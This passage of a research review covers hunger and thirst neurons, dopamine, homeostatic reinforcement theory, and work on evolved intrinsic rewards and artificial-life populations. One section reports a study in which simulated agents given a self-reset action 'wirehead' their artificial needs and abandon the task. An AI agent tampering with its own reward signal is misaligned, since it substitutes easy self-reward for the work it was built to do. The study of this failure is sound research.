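Adding learning to Hull's theory addresses two of the old criticisms. Money, or a light that predicts food, gains value because it leads to outcomes that reduce the drive, just as the ridge gained value from the berries.

Animals can learn in the same way to counter a disturbance before it happens. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and presented a distinctive cue before each injection. The rats' temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up early keeps it closer to its set point over the following hours.

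Dopamine neurons respond to food immediately, before it has been digested. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what food will do for the body, and that the reward is the estimated fall in drive. This extra assumption addresses the problem of injected food, because food in a vein has no taste and so its estimated benefit is zero.

Their main evidence is an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Only the animals that got water in the mouth switched to the yellow key. But when McFarland split the water between the two routes, the animals stopped responding after the same total amount, whichever way it had arrived. So what makes drinking rewarding can differ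 from what ends thirst.

The theory also helps explain the salt experiment in the previous section. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine responses to salt.

### The hunger neurons

The best-studied link between the body's energy supply and behaviour is a group of cells in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the brain. They are called AgRP neurons, after the agouti-related protein they produce. Fasting activates them, as does ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger. When researchers stimulate them, well-fed mice eat voraciously.

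According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice that lose their AgRP neurons stop eating and starve, whereas destroying these neurons in newborn mice has little effect on feeding. Presumably other circuits can take over if the loss comes early enough. The evidence on adults is not entirely consistent, as *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes.

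Hull's theory suggests that activity in such neurons should be unpleasant and switching them off should be rewarding. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoided stimulation of their AgRP neurons and of neurons that promote thirst. The researchers concluded that animals come to prefer cues associated with food and water because eating and drinking reduce an unpleasant signal.

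But AgRP neurons become less active before the animal has eaten anything. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded the neurons' activity through an optical fibre in mice that had fasted overnight. When a food pellet appeared, the signal began to fall at once and was 37% lower within five minutes. On average, 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Peanut butter in a container that the mice could see and smell but not eat lowered the signal by 39%.

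This doesn't fit easily with the simple version of drive reduction. If hunger is the activity of these neurons, it is mostly gone by the time the animal starts eating, so it is unclear why the animal eats at all.

In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) stimulated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour without food, and provided food only after the stimulation stopped. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect built up over about 30 minutes of stimulation, and waiting half an hour before providing food weakened it only modestly. The neurons seem to cause a lasting change elsewhere in the brain that keeps the animal eating after they stop firing.

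Thirst, by contrast, looks more like Hull's picture, in which the animal acts to end a signal that is still present. When the same researchers stimulated thirst neurons for an hour and then stopped, the mice drank no more than usual, but they drank eagerly if the stimulation continued while water was available. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* also presents work on thirst neurons by William Allen, Liqun Luo and colleagues at Stanford as support for drive reduction, at least for thirst.

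The early drop in AgRP activity may reflect a prediction of the coming meal's effect, which would fit Keramati and Gutkin's idea that the brain estimates the benefit of food from its sensory qualities. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) supports this reading. The sight and smell of food reduce AgRP activity, but the reduction lasts only if a slower signal that depends on calories follows.

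However, the forecast depends on more than need. In mice that had eaten freely, ordinary food had no effect on AgRP neurons, but peanut butter lowered their activity by 24%.

### How hunger changes dopamine

Dopamine neurons respond to many kinds of reward, so a hungry animal needs a way to favour food over water. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained 11 mice to tell two tones apart. After one tone, a mouse had five seconds to poke its nose into a port for a food pellet. After the other, it had to choose a different port to get water. They then tested the mice after a night without food or a night without water, playing both tones in every session.

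| | Hungry mice | Thirsty mice |
|---|---|---|
| Food trials completed | 68% | 28% |
| Water trials completed | 29% | 70% |
| Peak dopamine-neuron response to the food tone | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak dopamine-neuron response to the water tone | 4.6 | 8.4 |

Responses are measured in standard deviations above the resting level. Each need made the response to the matching tone stronger and longer. The response to the other tone was smaller but far from zero, so a cue can excite dopamine neurons even when the animal has little need for what the cue predicts.

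Mostly the same dopamine neurons responded to the food tone and the water tone. When Mamaligas and colleagues imaged individual neurons, 72% of those in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty mice responded to both tones. Hunger therefore can't work simply by making a separate set of dopamine neurons for food more active. Stimulating AgRP neurons in mice that had eaten and drunk freely strengthened the response to the food tone but not to the water tone.

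Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, investigated how AgRP neurons influence dopamine release, since they have no direct connection to the dopamine neurons. Stimulating AgRP neurons reduced the inhibition that dopamine neurons receive. In brain slices from stimulated mice, inhibitory signals reached the dopamine neurons 0.62 times a second, compared with 1.32 times in controls. Stimulation on its own did not raise the average dopamine level in the nucleus accumbens, but when food then appeared, the food triggered a much larger release of dopamine. Silencing AgRP neurons in hungry mice had the opposite effect.

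Stimulating AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, increased the dopamine response to food but reduced the response to cocaine. The response to a plastic tube also tended to fall, though not significantly. New chocolate-flavoured pellets produced only a modest response on the first day and a much larger one after the mice had tried them. So hunger seems to amplify the response to what the animal already knows is food, which means an innate need can act through a learned object.

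Dopamine also affected eating itself. After stimulating AgRP neurons, Bacharach and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared, and the mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the dopamine neurons between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference. When the researchers silenced them only as a mouse approached the food, the mouse approached as often as before but ate less.

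These results also suggest why AgRP activity can be reinforcing, as Chen and colleagues found, even though it is unpleasant. Hunger may be unpleasant in itself while making eating more rewarding.

Work on fruit flies fits the idea that needs change how dopamine neurons respond, rather than how active they are at rest. In *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states*, Lee, Chiang and colleagues (2025) examined 13 types of dopamine neuron in flies that had gone 24 hours without food or 16 hours without water, and found no significant change in baseline activity in any type.

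Hunger also changes behaviour that has no immediate connection with food. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) let nine hungry and eight well-fed mice get used to an empty arena, then put an unfamiliar object in it. The hungry mice spent longer exploring the object, though they did not approach it more often. They also spent more of the time with their tails exposed to it, which suggests they were less cautious, since a wary mouse keeps its tail behind its nose as it investigates.

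The tail of the striatum releases dopamine when a mouse retreats from a new object, and this release seems to help the mouse learn about possible threats. In hungry mice, the release was smaller on average and faded faster as they returned to the object. Artificially triggering dopamine release there made hungry mice explore less. Stimulating AgRP neurons in well-fed mice made them explore for longer and reduced the dopamine signal, while silencing these neurons in hungry mice had the opposite effects.

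Exploring an inedible object does not bring an animal closer to its energy set point, but it may be useful to a hungry animal, which has more to gain from taking risks in search of food. The reward formula does not include this effect, and a theory of hunger would have to include changes in caution as well as in the value of food.

### Saccharin, overeating and set points

Animals will work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin propose that its sweet taste leads the brain to overestimate how much it will reduce the drive.

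That is plausible if the estimate is innate, but if animals learn it, they should discover the mistake and lose interest. Beeler and colleagues (2012), cited by Keramati and Gutkin, reported that taste without nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food. The explanation therefore needs to specify how far experience can correct the estimate, which the theory does not do.

Overeating is harder to explain as a mistake about calories, because animals eat too much of foods that really are rich in energy. To cover it, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T for foods that are especially tasty:

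r = D(before) − D(after) + T

In the example above, a meal was worth −4 to an animal at its set point. A richer meal with the same energy but T = 8 is worth +4, so the animal keeps eating. With these numbers, it behaves exactly as if its energy set point had risen from 10 to 12. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that started hungry and had access to tasty food also settled above their set point.

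This describes overeating well, but it abandons much of Hull's idea. Because T is unrelated to need, the theory now has two sources of primary reward, and the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable no longer applies. The concession is probably right, since Berridge and Robinson's rats' enjoyment of sugar was separate from their wanting it, and the peanut butter result suggests that taste affects even the hunger neurons directly.

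The theory also takes the set points as given. Keramati and Gutkin treat them, along with the exponents, as quantities that evolution adjusts. Some researchers doubt that body weight has a set point, and argue that it settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the mathematics is the same, because the balance point can serve as H*, their symbol for the set point. That defends the equations, but "set point" then only describes where the body ends up without explaining why.

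Finally, the theory covers only rewards tied to bodily regulation. Keramati and Gutkin say they don't know how to extend it to novelty or social rewards, although the need for company may turn out to be regulated too. They also acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily stability for their offspring.

### When an agent can reset its own needs

A drive that stops when a need is met seems safer to build into a machine than one that has no limit. Pihlakas and Pyykkö have proposed bounded, homeostatic objectives for artificial agents, arguing that they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) tested whether such a limit also protects against shortcuts to the reward.

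The agents were small neural networks that learned by gradient training in a simulated grid of rooms. They had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and they earned up to 1 point for doing so quickly. They also had three artificial needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need grew over time, and relieving it earned a homeostatic reward equal to the fall in drive. Any growth in a need subtracted as much reward as relieving that growth added, so the total homeostatic reward could never exceed the starting drive of 0.75.

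Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Tampering with one's own reward signal in this way is called wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, agents learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

The reward did not favour this outcome. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, while the best solution that used the reset action once or twice earned at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The failing agents earned about 0.7. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed the reset less often than chance. Metoyer suggests that even random pressing kept the needs so low that the agents had little to gain from relieving them further, and that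 the frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. The study did not test this explanation.

Making the reset costly changed the result. These are the figures for the first task, under one set of training conditions:

| What the agent had | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 |
| Needs with a free reset | 1 |
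| Needs with a reset costing 0.01 | 3 |
| Needs with a reset costing 0.1 | 20 |
| Needs with a reset costing 1 | 20 |

The artificial needs helped a great deal when the agent could satisfy them only by acting on the world, but were worse than having no such needs when it could satisfy them without acting. The evidence comes from two simple tasks and one learning algorithm, and other training settings might have avoided the failure.

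The result shows that a limit on the reward is not enough to keep an agent on its task, even when doing the task would earn more. It does not refute the argument that limited drives make extreme behaviour less attractive, since these agents did no useful work but also did nothing extreme. Their behaviour depended on whether relief took less effort than the work it was meant to encourage. A hungry mouse has some protection against such easy relief, because the sight of food quietens its AgRP neurons only briefly unless calories follow.

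## Why selection rewards things other than reproduction

Theories of dopamine and of bodily needs take the primary rewards as given. Selection shaped those rewards, so one might expect animals to find only reproduction rewarding and to learn everything else as a means to it. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people care about anything besides having successful descendants.

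One difficulty with rewarding only reproduction is that the reward would rarely come. A bird rewarded only for surviving chicks would get a few rewards in its life, long after the thousands of meals and flights that contributed to them. It could not learn from so few rewards which berries were worth eating, whereas a bird that finds certain nutrients rewarding learns something at every meal. Samuelson and Swinkels credit this argument to the economist Arthur Robson.

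### The best reward for a given learner

Singh and colleagues turned the question into a search that a computer can carry out. For a learning agent A, the optimal reward function r* is

r* = arg max over r ∈ R of 𝔼[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here M is a world drawn from a distribution P, and h is the history of one life the agent spends in that world, learning from the reward function r. F(h) is the fitness of that life, and 𝔼 is the average over many worlds and lives. The search compares all the reward functions in a set R and picks the one with the highest average fitness.

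The set of candidate rewards must include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises. The optimal reward is the one in the set with the highest average fitness, so it can never do worse on average than the fitness-based reward. Suppose that birds rewarded only for chicks raise 1.2 chicks on average and birds rewarded for sweetness raise 2. The search would select the reward for sweetness. If the first group raised 3, it would select the reward for chicks. The guarantee covers only the average, so birds rewarded for sweetness might still do worse in an unusual environment. It also follows from the definition of the optimal reward, so only experiments can show whether other rewards do better than the fitness-based one, and by how much.

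In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested an agent that moved around a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating added to the agent's fitness and drinking did not, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward punished thirst. On a scale from −1 to 1, fitness peaked when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value helped. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

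### Opening boxes with nothing in them

The Boxes experiment tested whether an activity could become rewarding even while it had no use at all, whereas water had at least been necessary for eating. Singh and colleagues used the same grid of four rooms, each with nine squares, separated by barriers with gaps. Two boxes stay in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life, so there are six possible worlds. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step. The agent has to eat on that step, because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step.

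The agent starts life knowing almost nothing, learns the value of each action from prediction errors, and usually takes the action that looks best. Its reward depends on whether it is hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind. They judged each by how well the agent did with the best learning rate and amount of random exploration they found for that function.

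In one version, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. These were the winning rewards:

| State of the agent and boxes | Food all life: best reward | Food all life: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
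| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food was always available, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, whether or not it then ate. Rewarding opening gives the agent much more to learn from, because an agent choosing at random among its six actions at a closed box would open it one time in six, but would open it and then immediately eat only one time in 36.

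When food appeared only after 10,000 steps, halfway through the agent's life, the reward for opening a box was still −0.01, but the reward for every other hungry state was −0.05. The agent was always hungry before the food appeared, so a half-open box gave it the highest reward available. It spent that time learning where the boxes were and running between them, and once food appeared it ate at a nearly constant rate from the start. The agent with the best fitness-based reward had received −0.01 at every step until then, whatever it did, so it had learned nothing about using boxes and had to start learning when the food arrived.

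Singh and colleagues compare the foodless half of the agents' lives to a period of play. They wanted more broadly to explain behaviour like that of Harlow's monkeys, which worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without any outside reward. The simulated agents began opening boxes for their own sake before they had ever found food in one, so the attraction cannot be a secondary reward. It was built in because it had helped agents get food later in the lives that the search compared.

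The best reward function also gave a higher reward for eating when both boxes were open. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent does better by alternating between the boxes than by waiting at one. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

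Even the fitness-based rewards in the table include a small penalty for being hungry, which has more to do with how the agent learns than with the boxes. The agent's estimates begin near zero, so the penalty makes each action it tries look slightly worse than the actions it hasn't tried, and this leads it to explore. Fitness-based rewards without the penalty did far worse, though an agent with a different learning rule might not have needed it.

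### Rewarding what the agent has not done lately

In the second experiment, the useful reward depended on the agent's memory. The world was a 3 by 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent could not see the worm until it reached the worm's square. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random.

This agent was better at planning than the one in the Boxes experiment. It built a model of the world from counts of what had followed each action in each situation, and at every step it worked out the best plan according to that model. But it treated its current observation as a complete description of its situation, so it took no account of which corridors it had just searched, and its model predicted food where it had found food before.

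Singh and colleagues gave it rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action at once earns nothing from the second term, repeating it after two steps earns half of β₂, and repeating it after ten earns nine-tenths. These are averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps:

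| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life and then got stuck, because its plans relied on a false model. An agent that acted at random did much better. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which made the agent search the corridors systematically even though its model was still wrong. Without the small reward for eating, though, the agent would have walked past the worms.

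Each worm in this world appeared somewhere new, so exploration never stopped being useful. Engineers, by contrast, often treat exploration as a phase that a learner should finish as soon as possible.

### Limits that make proxies useful

Both experiments involve learners that could not make good use of a reward for fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that this is generally why a proxy reward helps, and they tested the idea by varying the agents' limits.

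They first let the agent see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching the worm could require planning up to eight steps ahead. An agent that planned no steps acted at random under any reward, and one that planned eight or more did perfectly well when rewarded only for eating. The novelty reward helped agents between these extremes, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

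They then returned to the hidden-worm task and compared the agent with one that remembered where it had looked and planned accordingly. Over long runs, the agent with memory ate 115 worms per thousand steps. The forgetful agent ate 75 with the novelty reward and fewer than 0.01 without it, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory.

In a third world, the agent could not tell apart two squares inside a dark room, and this limit called for almost the opposite reward. When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward strongly punished the agent for entering places where its model made errors, and it learned to take the long way round. It then ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for eating and 0.0903 for the best possible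 agent that avoided the room. The same principle led to an attraction to novelty in the corridors and an aversion to unpredictable places here, which is a reason not to look for one motive, such as curiosity, that selection should favour in every learner.

Short lives also limit what agents can learn from a simple reward for fitness. Singh and colleagues point out that the agents in the Boxes experiment could have learned the best behaviour from such a reward, given enough time, a stable world and a suitable learning rule. But they did not live long enough, and mistakes made while learning reduce lifetime fitness.

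If slow learning were the only problem, a reward with a temporary effect would be enough. Engineers use "shaping rewards" to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Eric Wiewiora showed that these are equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. The effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes could have worn off before the food arrived. No shaping reward could have helped the agent in the corridors, because the behaviour that was best according to its false model was itself the problem. An agent with lasting limits therefore needs lasting rewards, which fits the observation that an animal's interest in exploring persists without repeated pairing with food.

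Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a proxy. Their planning experiment supports this, but they did not prove it in general.

### Learned rewards that suit other learners

A reward function might also outlast the body and brain in which it first proved useful. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, using a neural network that issued rewards. In each simulated lifetime, a new agent with random initial behaviour learned only from the network's rewards. Gradient training then adjusted the network to increase the agent's total score on its actual task over its whole lifetime.

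In one task, a goal stayed hidden in the same place throughout an agent's lifetime of 200 attempts. The network learned to reward visits to unexplored places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward returning to it. Standard curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration after it had stopped being useful. In another task, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. The network began to punish the agent's preferred behaviour a few attempts before each swap, which weakened that preference and helped the agent adapt faster.

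Zheng and colleagues then tested the trained network with new kinds of agent. They reversed the effects of the movement commands, so that "left" moved the agent right, added four diagonal moves, or replaced the learning algorithm. The rewards still helped in every case. Two methods that pass on learned behaviour instead of rewards did badly after the reversal and could not be used directly with the new moves or the new algorithm.

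The rewards carried over because they depended on what happened to the agent, not on which command it had issued. This supports Rolls's point that genes need to specify only the goal. It also suggests an advantage over evolutionary time, since descendants with longer legs could keep the same appetites and learn to use the legs. But an agent that inherits only rewards must learn its behaviour from scratch. When the body stayed the same, one of the methods that passed on behaviour outperformed the learned rewards.

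The comparison with animals is weak in one respect. The network read the agent's entire history before issuing each reward, so it could respond to the agent's progress more than a taste for sugar does. It did much worse when it saw only the current moment.

### Why a taste can correct a belief

Samuelson and Swinkels explain proxies with a mathematical model of utility, the economists' measure of how much someone values an outcome. In the model, an animal decides whether to eat something. It reproduces with probability p if it eats and with probability q if it doesn't. It has a clue about each probability, but it interprets both clues by the same rule, even if one is much more reliable. Reproducing has a utility of 1 and eating itself has a utility of y. If δ is the animal's estimate of p − q, it eats when y + δ > 0.

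If the animal read its clues correctly, y should be 0, and it would do best by caring only about success. Otherwise the best y satisfies

𝔼[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

This means that the animal should be undecided in exactly those cases where eating and going without are, on average, equally good.

In one of the paper's examples, p varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the animal always knows it. The true q is 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so on average it overestimates its chances without food as 1/2. With y = 0, eating would be better by 1/6 on average in the cases where the animal is undecided. The best y is 1/3. An animal with no taste for eating succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 52.5% for one with this taste and 55.6% for one that knows q exactly.

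Better beliefs would serve animals even better than built-in likings, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that they are harder to evolve. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right amount of liking, even if carrots affect the body in complicated ways. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error.

In this model, the strength of a taste depends on the animal's mistakes in close decisions, so it need not match the importance of the outcome. An animal that likes sex and understands that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. Where an animal's judgement is nearly worthless, the urge should be overwhelming. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People can put it off for only a few seconds, presumably because they rarely have good evidence that they should.

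The same reasoning can explain temptation. A hunter may be able to judge whether today's trip is dangerous, but can't tell much from a few good years about whether famine will come next year. It therefore makes sense for the hunter's own judgement to count for more in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat meat that is already on the fire. Selection could achieve this by making food in plain sight unpleasant to resist. This would make cashews in a bowl on the table harder to leave alone than cashews in the pantry. This account of why a cue's pull might be useful complements the work on dopamine, which concerns how that pull arises.

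### Why happiness is relative

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) ask how large the reward for a given success should be. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument with two defects. The brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, which they scale from 0 to 1, and the animal cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount.

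Suppose a forager chooses between a tree that yields 10 fruits on average and one that yields 9, each with a standard deviation of 1. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, the better tree would bring only 0.01 more happiness on average, which the forager might not notice. Now suppose happiness is 0 below 9.5 fruits and 1 above. The better tree yields more than 9.5 fruits 69% of the time and the worse one 31%, so expected happiness differs by 0.38.

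Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is the best happiness function under their assumptions. But if the season improves and the trees yield 50 and 49, a step at 9.5 is useless because both yields exceed it. The threshold has to move with what the forager can expect. Past harvests are evidence of what to expect, so people get used to success. Other people's harvests are evidence too, so a neighbour's good fortune raises the threshold. In the model, people eventually get used to their neighbours' success as well, and the discontent it causes fades.

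A forager who can foresee all this faces a conflict, because a big harvest today will make tomorrow's harder to enjoy. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that separating the utility that guides choices from the utility that people later experience would reduce this conflict. People do routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. Berridge and Robinson found a similar separation in the brain, between wanting and liking, while the economists derived theirs from a design problem.

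### Whether evolution took this route

All this work shows that rewards for means can be advantageous, but it is much weaker evidence that selection produced animals' rewards for these reasons. The economists calculate where selection would end up and leave out the path. Singh and colleagues tested every candidate on their list, but they chose what the list could contain, and they included the novelty term because they expected it to lead to systematic exploration. Zheng and colleagues used gradients to direct the search, as did Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*.

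Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used a method closer to natural selection to find rewards for the task with food and water. The method, genetic programming, evolves a population of small computer programs over generations. The evolved rewards beat the best one from the exhaustive search. Adding two or four irrelevant random variables to the programs' inputs slowed progress relatively little. Selection can therefore find useful proxies without a complete list of candidates, at least in one small world where the researcher scored every agent's fitness.

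It is unclear how precisely evolution would have to tune such rewards. The narrow range of useful punishments for thirst suggests that many mutations would do harm. But when Sorg and colleagues rounded the reward weights from the dark room and from a similar world with a strong wind, the same rounded reward worked almost perfectly in both.

An arbitrary proxy may not help. Singh and colleagues mention many cases in which agents learned to reach rewarded subgoals but never reached the goal. Metoyer gave agents artificial needs to see new views and open doors, and found that letting these needs become satisfied did not improve exploration beyond what the subgoal rewards achieved alone. The argument for proxies therefore applies only to those that pass a test of lifetime fitness.

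Hamidi and Deacon first published a more basic objection in 2025. They argue that tracing rewards or set points back to "evolution" only postpones the question, because a formal account of goals needs a formal account of the process that generates them, and that process already requires organisms that maintain and copy themselves. They propose starting from two chemical reactions that keep each other going, one making catalysts and the other enclosing them in a container.

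This complaint about completeness seems right, but explaining why thirst became unpleasant does not require explaining the origin of life. Hamidi and Deacon also acknowledge that they have not shown how their chemical process would give rise to selection in a brain. Their related point about optimisation is more damaging. They hold that evolution keeps producing new ways of living that no single scale can rank, such as those of grass and grasshoppers, whereas F(h) ranks every life by one number that a researcher has defined. Simulated populations that evolve with no stated fitness function do not use such a number.

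## What simulated populations evolve when no goal is given

David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated population with no given goal for *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991). Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. Agents that found enough food reproduced, and agents that ran out of energy or health died. No other feedback determined whose genes spread.

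Each agent inherited two small neural networks. An action network turned what the agent sensed into a movement, and learning changed it during the agent's life. An evaluation network turned the same information into a single number for how good the situation was. This second network never changed during life, so it acted as an innate standard of what was worth having.

Nobody chose the weights of the evaluation network, which set how much each input counts. An agent whose network happened to rate carnivores highly would learn to approach them and would probably die young, while one whose network rated plants highly would learn to eat them and leave more offspring. Selection could therefore favour useful goals without researchers listing the candidates or scoring each life, which they had done in the searches for good rewards.

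### How one step teaches the agent

The original paper did not report its learning rates or provide code. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and published all the settings. Their agents see up to four squares in each direction. A plant on the next square produces an input of 1, which falls evenly with distance to 0.5 at four squares. The agents also sense their own health and energy.

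After each move, the agent compares its new evaluation, E, with the previous one:

r = E(now) − E(before)

If r is positive, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar circumstances, and if r is negative, less likely. Two on-off outputs in the action network encode the four directions. For one weight leading to one of these outputs, the rule comes to

change in weight = 0.05 × sign(r) × (b − p) × x

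where x is the input, p is the probability that the output would switch on, and b is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose an agent sees a plant four squares to the east, and its evaluation network responds only to plants in that direction, with a weight of 1. When the agent steps east, the input rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the evaluation from 0.62 to 0.66, so the sign of r is +1. If the output had a 50% chance of switching on and did, its weight from the plant input rises by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. The agent repeats the update up to 20 times, stopping early if its network produces the successful move again.

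This resembles the temporal-difference error, except that these agents inherit their values instead of learning them from rewards. The rule also doesn't depend on the size of r, so a step towards a distant plant can produce as much learning as an escape from a carnivore.

### What the rerun confirmed

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each strategy and measured how long the whole population lasted. They stopped every trial after 2,000 steps.

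| Strategy | Mean survival (steps) | Populations alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

This supports two of the original conclusions. Populations that combined learning with evolution lasted longest, and learning alone was better than evolution alone. Adding evolution to learning extended survival by only 61 steps, about 6%. That figure understates the advantage, because more of the combined populations were still alive when the trials reached their cutoff.

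Agents that evolved without learning died out sooner than agents that wandered at random, which is evidence against the idea that evolution alone produces competent agents. This may be because mutations do damage immediately, while selection needs many generations to find improvements, and 2,000 steps may have been too few.

Selection had not shaped the evaluation networks of the learning-only agents, yet their populations lasted nearly as long as the best ones. Most of the survival benefit in this experiment therefore came from something other than evolved goals, so longer survival does not show that useful goals evolved.

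The form of the controller mattered more than evolution did. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried agents that used two soft if-then rules in place of each network. These populations lasted an average of 1,277 steps with learning and evolution and 1,149 with learning alone, both longer than any of the neural populations lasted. With evolution alone, they averaged 1,013 steps, well above a random walk, so evolution's failure in the neural agents did not extend to all controllers.

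The rerun was too short to test two of Ackley and Littman's most interesting observations, which came from runs of more than three million steps. One is the Baldwin effect, in which selection gradually makes a learned behaviour innate. Agents first learned to approach plants because their evaluation networks favoured plants, and their descendants later approached plants from birth. The other is shielding, in which agents with a good enough inborn action network can survive despite a bad evaluation network, so selection stops removing bad evaluation networks. If this is right, a useful innate goal can evolve and then decay while the behaviour remains.

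### Foraging without rewards or learning

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) also left out innate evaluations. Their agents have no reward and learn nothing during life. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with random noise added to the weights. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

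The largest worlds have more than a million squares and over 60,000 agents, each with its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. The networks have no memory, so an agent's choice depends only on what it senses at that moment. Agents need water and energy to stay alive and must collect extra biomass to reproduce. The total biomass in the world is constant, and an agent that dies drops what it was carrying.

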